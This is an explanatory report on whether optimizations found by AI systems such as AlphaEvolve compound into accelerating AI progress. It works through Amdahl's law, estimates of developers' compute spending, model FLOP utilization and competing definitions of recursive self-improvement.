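# Whether AI-discovered optimizations compound into accelerating AI progress

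## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI systems now write and improve some of the software that trains and runs AI systems. An AI-discovered optimization is a change to code, scheduling, hardware or a training method that comes mainly from an AI system and gives the same result with fewer resources, or a better result with the same resources. For example, AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, sped up one operation in the training of the company's Gemini models, which shortened that training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so its optimization helped produce successors to the models it uses.

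That circle suggests that AI progress will keep accelerating, because better AI makes AI development cheaper and cheaper development yields better AI. The same fact is also consistent with the developer saving 1% once and then improving its models exactly as fast as before. To decide between these, we need to know where the money goes and how one gain affects the next.

### Where a developer's compute goes

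Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, and a developer buys it for four purposes. Final training is the run that produces a released model. Experiment compute is used for the research runs around final training. Serving users means running the finished model for customers, which engineers call inference. Research inference compute, the newest of the four, runs AI agents that do research inside the company, such as writing code and launching experiments.

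*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, the figures, based on stock-market filings, are 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), tests of ideas, and models that were never released. The estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than arithmetic, and chips probably stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Engineers track how fully chips are used with model FLOP utilization (MFU), the arithmetic a model needs per second divided by the most its chips could do per second.

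There is less evidence on the split between research and everything else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, or about 42% of its total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The rest went to serving users, staff and other costs.

Almost nothing is public about research inference. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on developers' spending on it and found none. They do quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and it could still be small.

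### Kernels, schedulers and training methods

Most reported optimizations concern one of three things.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. The chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. A good matrix multiplication kernel therefore cuts the matrices into blocks that fit into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and uses each block as often as possible before fetching another. It computes the same result as a slower kernel, up to rounding, in less time.

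A scheduler is a program that assigns computing jobs to machines in a data centre. Jobs need processor time and memory in different proportions, so a machine whose memory is full may still have idle processors that no other job can use. A better rule for assigning jobs gets more work out of the same machines.

A training method consists of the rule for adjusting the numbers inside a model as it learns, the choice and order of the data, and the layout of the network. A new method can save money, but it may also produce a better model than the old method could have produced at any affordable price. A faster kernel or a tighter schedule can improve a model only indirectly, through what the developer does with the compute it frees.

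Researchers measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer needs half the compute to reach the same capability, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in text-prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an average factor of about 2.5 a year, though we can't tell from two end points whether the pace rose along the way. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which puts software improvements and added compute on a single scale.

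### Three things that can follow from a 1% gain

Suppose an AI system finds a change that cuts the cost of training by 1%. The table shows that gain and the further gains it causes over five rounds of development. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each gain causes a further gain that is half its size in the middle column and 1.5 times its size in the last column.

| Round | One-time saving | Shrinking chain (×0.5) | Growing chain (×1.5) |
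|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13% | 3.38% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06% | 5.06% |
| Sum after five rounds | 1% | 1.94% | 13.19% |
| Sum if the rounds never end | 1% | 2% | no limit |

The feedback in the shrinking chain doubles the value of the original discovery, but the total gain levels off at 2%. With a multiplier of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total would be 10%, so feedback can be valuable without accelerating progress. With a multiplier of exactly 1, each round would add another 1% indefinitely, and progress would be steady. Progress speeds up only if the multiplier is above 1. These cases are hard to tell apart early on, because measurement error could easily be larger than the difference between them. In the first three rounds, a multiplier of 0.9 gives gains of 1%, 0.9% and 0.81%, while a multiplier of 1.1 gives 1%, 1.1% and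 1.21%.

The table makes two important simplifications. All its rounds are equally long, although a loop could also accelerate by delivering gains of the same size at ever shorter intervals. It also includes only the gains that follow from one discovery, whereas in the growth models of Cunningham and colleagues, researchers keep making discoveries whatever happens to any single gain. In those models, weak feedback therefore makes growth slow down but not stop.

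One optimization can cause another only through a chain of intermediate steps. The saving might go toward a larger training run, which yields a more capable model. That model adds to research effort, which is human labour, AI labour and experiment compute combined into one quantity, and the extra effort leads to the next optimization. Economists describe the strength of each link in this chain by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. Estimating the links that involve capability requires a way to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

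### Savings without acceleration, speed without feedback

Evidence for a loop would have to show that earlier savings caused later ones to come sooner or be larger. A long list of savings does not show this by itself. If an agent finds a 1% saving every month for five years, costs fall by 45% in total, but the sixtieth month brings the same proportional gain as the first. The savings may also be unrelated, since engineers may have pointed the agent at a different piece of code each month.

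Fast progress is not proof of feedback either, because the inputs from outside have also been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. They also adopt a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Combined with the lower figure for compute, this means effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from a period when AI systems contributed little to research, and more money, chips and people are enough to explain it.

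The test therefore has to hold outside inputs constant. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, training compute or similar inputs. No developer is going to freeze hiring and chip orders to test this, so researchers have to estimate what would happen if one did.

The boundary between inside and outside is also less clear than the definition suggests. A better model earns more revenue, which the company can spend on chips to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies, and they count it as a separate loop in their fuller models. An optimization that leads to the next one by raising revenue may still be part of a feedback loop, though probably a slower one than a loop that runs through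 software alone.

### Recursive self-improvement, and what people mean by it

The statistician I. J. Good published this idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The writer Vernor Vinge later quoted this prediction in *Technological Singularity*.

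Good's premises establish that a better machine could follow, but not how much better it would be or how much effort its successor would take. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects this and some thirty other formulations. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably" because his premises leave this gap. If ideas become harder to find, or if another input such as compute runs short, a machine that designs better machines may lead to smaller improvements with each generation.

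Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it. In a 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process capable of real progress in developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for runaway improvement. He thought anything resembling human-scale progress was very unlikely. The table shows why this view is appealing, since steady growth needs a multiplier of exactly 1. But the argument is weaker when outside inputs grow, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can look steady for years if someone keeps adding chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth in traditional industries in roughly this way. By 2013 Yudkowsky had framed the question quantitatively. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the key issue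 as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional cognitive ability a system gets from investing what it has in improving itself.

The phrase now has at least three meanings. METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, distinguishes them as follows in a 2026 note on the economics paper.

- **Any feedback at all** from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. METR finds this usage with Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others. Forethought, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is just as inclusive and applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work.
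- **Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth**, so that the growth rate itself rises. METR attributes this to the researcher Nathan Lambert.
- **Full automation**, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark take this view in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and add that AI has not reached that point.

Clark alone has used the term in two ways. In a June 2026 newsletter quoted by Cunningham, he distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity.

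An AI-written kernel that shortens the next model's training by 1% is recursive self-improvement under the first of the three definitions. That definition is broad, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology in human history has contributed to its own improvement. The kernel clearly does not meet the third definition as long as people choose the problem, check the result and run the rest of the project. The second definition depends on whether progress accelerates, which nobody can tell from the kernel alone. Full automation would not settle that either, because a fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns, while a laboratory full of people could in principle accelerate with AI help.

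METR and its co-authors gave up "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term for this reason and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which is also the subject of this report. This is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", which the economics paper defines as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The acceleration can also be temporary, because feedback may be strong enough to sustain it for a while and then weaken as some input runs short.

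### Questions to put to a reported optimization

The order matters, since a gain that fails early leaves little for the later questions to work on.

1. What share of the developer's total cost does the improved piece account for? A large speedup of a small piece is a small saving.
2. How far was that piece from the hardware's limit, and how much room is left?
3. Will the gain survive the next generation of chips, or will engineers have to find it again?
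4. If the developer puts the saved compute into a larger training run, how much more capable is the resulting model?
5. If the change makes inference cheaper, how many more AI research workers can the developer run for the same money, and is there experiment compute to keep them busy?
6. Does the change lower the cost of something developers could already do, or does it raise what a model can do?
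7. Are further gains of the same kind getting harder to find?
8. Has the AI system measurably sped up the development of its own successor, compared with what the developer would have managed without it?
9. With all the paths of feedback added together, does each gain cause a larger one or a smaller one?
10. When the developer announces that recursive self-improvement has begun, which of the three definitions does its evidence meet?

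## Estimating the share of total cost an optimization touches

An optimization's effect on AI progress depends on how much it cuts the cost of the whole job, but developers usually announce how much faster the improved part runs.

Set the total time of a job to 1, and let f be the share that one piece takes. The rest takes 1 − f. If engineers make the piece s times faster, its time falls from f to f/s, and the job now takes 1 − f + f/s. The saving is the old total minus the new one:

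saving = 1 − (1 − f + f/s) = f(1 − 1/s)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than that part's share of the total time. If a part takes a tenth of the time, doubling its speed saves 5% of the total, making it ten times faster saves 9%, and making it infinitely fast saves 10%. The same calculation works for money if the part's share is measured in cost.

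### What a 23% faster kernel saved

AlphaEvolve's kernel optimization is a good first case because Google DeepMind published both the kernel's speedup and the resulting saving in total training time. Its May 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that making one matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

*AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes the change. Google's engineers had written a rule that set the size of the kernel's blocks for each matrix shape. AlphaEvolve proposed new versions of the rule and timed them on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The team collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve work on half of them, and used the other half to test whether the new rule worked on shapes it hadn't been tuned on. On average, the kernel ran 23% faster than with the engineers' rule.

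Google DeepMind did not publish the kernel's share of training time, f, but Amdahl's law gives an estimate. If "23% faster" means a speedup of s = 1.23, then 1 − 1/s is 0.187, and f is 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If it means the kernel takes 23% less time, f is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Both results use a saving rounded to 1%. The true saving could be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, which on the first reading puts f between 2.7% and 8%.

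The estimate also assumes that the 23% average weights each matrix shape by its share of the kernel's time in training. If it is a plain average over shapes, and the shapes that take up most of that time gained only 5%, for example, the kernel's share of total training time would be 21%.

If the kernel takes up 5.3% of Gemini's training time, which is the best guess, even an infinitely fast kernel would shorten training by at most 5.3%. The table shows what happens if AlphaEvolve repeatedly speeds up the same kernel by 23%. Percentages in the table are of the original training time.

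| Speedup | Kernel's time beforehand | Saving | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.35% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2nd | 4.35% | 0.81% | 1.81% |
| 3rd | 3.53% | 0.66% | 2.47% |
| 4th | 2.87% | 0.54% | 3.01% |
| 5th | 2.34% | 0.44% | 3.45% |
| No end to the speedups | | | 5.35% |

The savings shrink even though AlphaEvolve speeds up the kernel by the same percentage each time. A better agent could keep saving a full percentage point by finding larger speedups, but it would need 23%, 30%, 43% and 74% in turn, and then a fifth that made the kernel almost four times faster. After that, the kernel would take about a third of a percent of the original total time, so no agent could save another full point from it. Hardware limits would probably stop the series much earlier.

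### The part left unimproved

Cunningham and colleagues put the same point in a more general form. Let A be the efficiency of the whole development process, and suppose that the process has two necessary parts with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Cost is the inverse of efficiency, and the costs of the two parts add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI helps only with the second part. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ then equals the second part's share of total cost, which is Amdahl's law for small gains. If that share is 5%, a 1% rise in the part's efficiency raises overall efficiency by about 0.05%. As A₂ grows, the second part's share falls towards zero, and so does the elasticity.

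Suppose, for illustration, that each part initially costs 50 and AI halves the cost of the second part in every round. Over four rounds, the total falls from 100 to 75, 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. Overall efficiency rises by 33% in the first round, then by 20%, 11% and 6%, although AI makes the same proportional progress on the second part each time. By the end, the first part accounts for 94% of the total cost.

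Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" in AI progress. While the part AI can improve is a large share of the total, the feedback may be strong enough for progress to accelerate. As that share shrinks, the spurt stalls unless AI also speeds up work on the other part. A developer could therefore measure real acceleration for some time without knowing whether it will last.

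A better matrix kernel doesn't reduce the time that chips in large training runs spend communicating with each other. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) contains production measurements for five models on 384 to 1,664 chips. Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of their training time. Chips can also compute and communicate simultaneously, and then the two times don't simply add. In that case, a faster kernel may save less time than Amdahl's law implies, or none if the chips finish their arithmetic early and wait for data.

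Which parts AI can improve probably depends on how much time and compute it takes to check a result. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in areas such as inference, where checking takes little of either, than in the design of model architectures, where it takes a lot. AlphaEvolve fits this expectation, since it needs a program that scores every candidate automatically. An agent can time a kernel repeatedly, while a new architecture may need a long training run to show whether it is better.

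### AlphaEvolve's other gains

AlphaEvolve's other reported gains are percentages of different quantities. The last two rows come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update the company published a year after the announcement.

| Change | Reported gain | Percentage of what | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | 0.7% | Google's worldwide computing resources | How much of this is on AI chips |
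| FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% | Speed of one kernel, in a model that serves users | The kernel's share of the model's running time |
| Code around that kernel | 15% | Speed of the steps before and after it | The share of those steps |
| TPU circuit | No figure | | Chip area and power saved |
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% | Data written to storage per unit of data requested | Effect on the cost of computing |
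| Compiler strategies | Nearly 9% | Storage space that software takes up | Effect on running time |

The scheduling gain is the easiest to interpret because it is already a share of total capacity and needs no correction by f. The new rule ranks the machines that could take a job based on their free processor time and memory. Novikov and colleagues first tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and measurements after deployment confirmed the result. Google describes the recovery as continuous, meaning that about 0.7% of capacity is available at any moment that would otherwise sit idle, not that another 0.7% is recovered each year. Google's machines also do much work unrelated to AI development, so we can't tell how much of the recovered capacity helped to build Gemini.

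FlashAttention is a common way of computing attention, the operation through which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The 32.5% speedup is the largest number in the announcement and the least useful for estimating total cost. If the FlashAttention kernel took 10% of the model's running time, the speedup would save about 2.5% of the total, and at 30% it would save about 7%. Both shares are guesses. The speedup applies to a model in use, so it doesn't reduce training time.

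For the TPU circuit, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic unit, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues report that the software Google uses later in chip design had independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve may therefore have saved almost nothing extra, although an earlier fix can still be convenient. The 2026 update describes an AlphaEvolve circuit as part of Google's next generation of TPUs, but again gives no figure.

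Later posts contain no new number for Gemini's training time. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeats the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures unchanged. Neither the May 2026 update nor *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports a further reduction. Google may have made further reductions and kept them private.

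The 2026 posts include a much larger training gain at Klarna, a payments company, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. By Amdahl's law, halving the total time requires changing parts that took at least half of it. The gain therefore had to come from a much broader change than a rule for block sizes in one kernel, and Klarna's engineers describe "deep architectural rewrites". Klarna's original code may also have had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

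All of these figures come from Google or its customers, and InfoQ (2026) notes that no independent benchmarks accompany them. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis found the efficiency gains impressive but too thinly documented to evaluate in depth. He asked the team to publish how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing its results had required, including for the failures. The developer has to subtract those costs from the saving. The kernel work probably saved far more than it cost, since by the team's account it replaced a long manual effort with days of automated experiments. The white paper gives the length of that manual effort as several months, while the announcement gives it as weeks.

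### How much of the compute goes to training

A 1% saving on training cuts a developer's total compute spending by less than 1%. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute, only about a tenth of it on final training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent another $1.8 billion on serving users.

That tenth is a rough estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips that ran for 90 to 165 days. The spending totals come from press reports on investor documents, which relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. OpenAI had also spread its research compute costs over several years, and Epoch AI guessed two. If it had assumed three, the final runs would have taken about 8% of research and development compute.

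The share that Denain and Wu found at MiniMax is higher in large part because of a family of video models. Without those models, the share is about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research spending behind them. The share can also change quickly. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would grow to about $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final training run that year used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

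The newest evidence on the wider split comes from Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. Serving took at most 27% of compute spending, compared with up to 44% a year earlier. Training and research together are therefore a large target for optimization at Anthropic, but the company does not disclose how it splits spending between them.

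The next table applies a 1% saving to Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024. The kernel was Google's, so the table shows only how much the overall saving depends on which compute the optimization affects. The middle row assumes, for illustration, that the optimization affects half of the compute outside the final training runs.

| Where the 1% applies | Money saved | Share of research and development compute | Share of all compute |
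|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | $5 million | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Final runs and half of the rest | $27 million | 0.55% | 0.40% |
| All research and development compute | $50 million | 1.00% | 0.74% |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of ten, so most of the value of a faster training kernel depends on whether it also speeds up experiments. Separately, a 1% saving on a final run of 90 to 165 days brings the model forward by only one or two days.

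### When experiments get faster too

An experiment benefits from an optimization if it runs the same operation on the same kind of chip and spends a similar share of its time on that operation. Large trial runs are likely to meet these conditions because they resemble the final run, and so are training runs for models that a developer never releases.

AlphaEvolve's rule also helps researchers. Novikov and colleagues point out that searching for good block sizes by trial interrupts researchers, because they have to repeat the search whenever a matrix shape changes. Experiments change shapes often. A rule that gives good block sizes for new shapes can save researchers that wait, and the 1% doesn't include this benefit.

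Other experiments gain little from a faster kernel. Denain and Wu describe research computing as full of pauses between runs, failed jobs and debugging, and a faster kernel saves nothing while a chip is idle. If chips are idle for 30% of the time a developer pays for, a 1% saving on running jobs cuts the total bill by at most 0.7%. An experiment with a new architecture may not use the kernel at all.

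The kernel also helps little when the experiment consists largely of generating text, as with synthetic data and much of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. In training, a chip multiplies large matrices and can use each block many times. During generation, a model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for each answer, so the matrices that hold its current inputs have few rows. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that reading the model's weights then accounts for most of the data the multiplication moves. Memory speed can then become the limit, and better block sizes cannot remove the need to read the weights. The cost model in *RPEG* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, makes the same assumption about generation.

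As developers move compute from ordinary training to reinforcement learning, the share of total cost (f) falls for training kernels and rises for kernels that speed up generation, even if the kernels themselves don't change. Judging a new optimization therefore requires a recent breakdown of compute, but the detailed public estimates for OpenAI are from 2024.

### Ten savings of 1%

An agent can optimize more than one kernel, and a developer can combine many small gains across its software. Ten independent savings of 1% leave 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of the original cost. Training then costs 9.6% less, so the same budget buys 10.6% more of it.

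Savings multiply in this way when they act on different factors of the cost. The cost of a training run is the number of training steps times the time per step times the price of that time, so the saving from a method that needs fewer steps multiplies with the saving from a kernel that shortens each step. Savings on separate parts of the same step add. Ten kernels that each save 1% of the original step time save 10% together, close to the 9.6% they would save if their savings multiplied.

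For comparison, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, developers gain 10.6% in about 33 days. To triple efficiency with 1% savings alone, a developer would need about 110 of them a year, or one about every three days. The comparison is only about size, because a faster kernel gets more compute out of the chips rather than reducing the compute a model needs.

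The reply is stronger if AI systems can improve many different pieces. If those pieces account for half of the total cost, AI can at most double overall efficiency. At 90% the limit is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. A new training method can also affect almost the whole cost of a run, because each training step it eliminates saves that step's arithmetic, memory traffic and communication.

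## Measuring how much room is left below the hardware's limit

Amdahl's law shows how much time a developer would save if one part of the work took no time. No kernel can run in zero time, because a chip can do only so much arithmetic per second. The speedup still available from optimization therefore also depends on how close the software already is to that limit.

### Calculating MFU

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOPs per token for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes 2 + 4. The formula for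 MFU is then:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip)

Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and each chip processed about 380 tokens a second. That takes 6 × 65 billion × 380, or 148 trillion FLOP per second. An A100's peak is 312 trillion, so MFU was 47.5%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5% for the same run, because it also counts the arithmetic of attention, which the factor of 6 leaves out. The run took about 21 days and would have taken a little over ten at 100% utilization.

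### When memory sets the limit

Engineers use the roofline model, named after the shape of its graph, to work out when memory speed holds a chip below its peak:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × FLOPs per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and FLOPs per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it reads. In round numbers, Nvidia's H100 can do 1,000 trillion FLOPs per second and read 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so it has to do about 300 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak. The large matrix multiplications in training usually exceed this ratio because they use each parameter for thousands of tokens at once.

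Text generation falls far short of the chip's peak because it produces each answer one token at a time. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two FLOPs per token, so the chip does 1 FLOP for every byte it reads. This limits it to about 0.3% of its peak. If the chip works on 32 answers together, it reads each parameter once for all 32, and the limit rises to about 11%.

Attention makes it harder for a chip to generate more answers at once. For each answer, the chip stores data about all the earlier tokens and rereads it for every new token, and answers can't share these reads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token. A 100,000-token conversation would need 52 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version that takes 70 kilobytes per token.

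A kernel with an MFU of 1% may already be as fast as its chip allows. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a paper on automated design of recommendation models, measures an MFU of 1.43% for one such model in training. A better kernel could probably deliver only a small part of the seventyfold speedup that reaching 100% would mean, because models of this kind mostly look up stored values and do little arithmetic.

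### What large training runs achieve

Google introduced MFU in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. The table compares the PaLM run with those of three later models. BF16 and FP8 are 16-bit and 8-bit number formats. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only the parameters each token uses. Beam, an open model from the company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token.

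| Run | Type | Chips | Precision | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | Dense | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 2,048 H800 | FP8 for much of the work | 39% or 44%, against the BF16 peak |
| Beam, main training | Mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 21% steady, 18% on average |
| Beam, texts up to 32,000 tokens | Mixture of experts | GB300 | BF16 | 13.7% |
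| Beam, texts up to 512,000 tokens | Mixture of experts | GB300 | BF16 | 7.7% |

The Llama figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the Beam figures from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dense models have reached higher figures than any of these. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for a 175-billion-parameter model that ByteDance trained on 12,288 chips.

A newer chip can do more work than an older one even when it runs at a lower percentage of its peak. Beam's 21% is about 470 trillion FLOP per second on a GB300, while Llama 3's 41% was 400 trillion on an H100.

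The GB300 can do much better than that. In tests of Nvidia's own training software, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 trillion FLOP per second on each GB300 for DeepSeek-V3. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports a total that works out to about 1,060 trillion per chip for a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 of them. Both figures are more than twice Beam's. The models differ, and lower precision can account for part of such a gap, but the difference suggests that many developers have far more room to improve than those using the best-tuned software. Nvidia's software has had similar room to improve. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), from ByteDance, reports up to 1.88 times the MFU of an earlier version on a 352-billion-parameter model.

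### How the percentages mislead

A training run's utilization depends on which peak its speed is divided by. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 558 trillion FLOP per second per chip on 128 H100s. That is 56% of the official BF16 peak of 989 trillion, and 70% of the 794.5 trillion that the paper treats as achievable in practice. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" peak, twice the official BF16 figure, for matrices in which half of the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Against that peak, the run's utilization would be 28%. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so dividing by the sparse peak makes the maximum possible speedup look twice as large as it is.

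Comparisons across precisions are misleading in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 did much of its arithmetic in FP8, but Zhao and colleagues divide by the BF16 peak. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so a run that used FP8 well enough could exceed 100% by their measure. Dividing by the FP8 peak instead turns the 39% into about 19%. The fairest figure is between the two, because parts of the model still ran in higher precision.

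Measured utilization also depends on which arithmetic counts as useful. Zhao and colleagues report 43.7% if they count the full attention matrix and 38.9% if they count only the half that a language model needs, since each token attends only to earlier ones.

Recomputation causes a larger discrepancy. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and compute them again when needed. An older formula from Nvidia's engineers includes this repeated work, so it counts 8 FLOPs per parameter instead of 6. If a chip runs at 50% of its peak by that count, its MFU is 37.5%, because a quarter of the arithmetic is repeated. MFU, properly calculated, excludes the repeated work, but some reported speeds include it.

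*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip that is fetching data also counts as busy.

### Reinforcement learning and serving

Generating answers takes most of the computing resources in reinforcement learning. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for this stage of Beam, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text for every chip training the model. Roughly four fifths of the chips were therefore generating text, which uses little of their arithmetic capacity. The company's MFU figures don't cover reinforcement learning.

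Other studies measure idle time instead. When training can't start until every answer is finished, chips that finish early sit idle until the longest answer is done. *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took about 70% of each training step on 32 H800s. Chip activity peaked near 80%, then fell to zero as the chips ran out of answers to work on. Estimates of idle time vary with the task. *TIDE* (2026) puts it at up to 30% of chip time, while *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) measured an average of 50% on one workload. *BatchGen* (2026) found that the last eight or fewer of 256 answers took up 30% to 80% of the generation time in its tests.

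If chips are idle half the time, better scheduling could double the speed without making any kernel faster. Reflection avoided much of this idle time by running generation and training independently, though the trainer still needs a steady supply of finished answers.

Developers rarely publish MFU for serving users, but the roofline gives a rough idea. Zhao and colleagues describe a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. On the round H100 numbers, that batch size limits the expert's multiplications to about 11% of peak. Sending tokens over the network to the experts and back through 61 layers takes about 15 milliseconds for each new token, so the system can't generate more than about 67 tokens a second for each answer, however fast the kernels are. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a network 18 times as fast would raise this limit to about 1,200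 tokens a second, but nobody had tested that.

### Where the lost time goes

Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Such models split their work into many small multiplications that don't use a chip's full capacity. They also have to send tokens between chips to reach the right experts. When the experts are spread over several machines, this communication can take up to 60% of training time without careful tuning. Sorting tokens by expert adds about 9% to the time per layer, even after optimization.

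Average utilization can therefore be low even when the kernels are very good. If a run has an MFU of 40% and spends half its time on matrix multiplication, the multiplications must be running at 80% of peak. Perfect multiplication kernels would cut the total time by only 10%, and any further savings would have to come from what the chips do between multiplications.

But the pieces also affect one another. In Beam's training, a small kernel that rescales numbers between layers occupied so many of the chip's processing units that communication stalled. Reflection replaced it with another existing kernel, and the time per training step fell by 10%. Part of that saving was communication time, so the kernel's own share of the running time would probably have understated the benefit of replacing it.

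Chips also sit idle when engineers divide a model's layers among them, because the chips holding later layers must wait for the earlier layers to finish. For DeepSeek-V3, this idle time took up 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second step.

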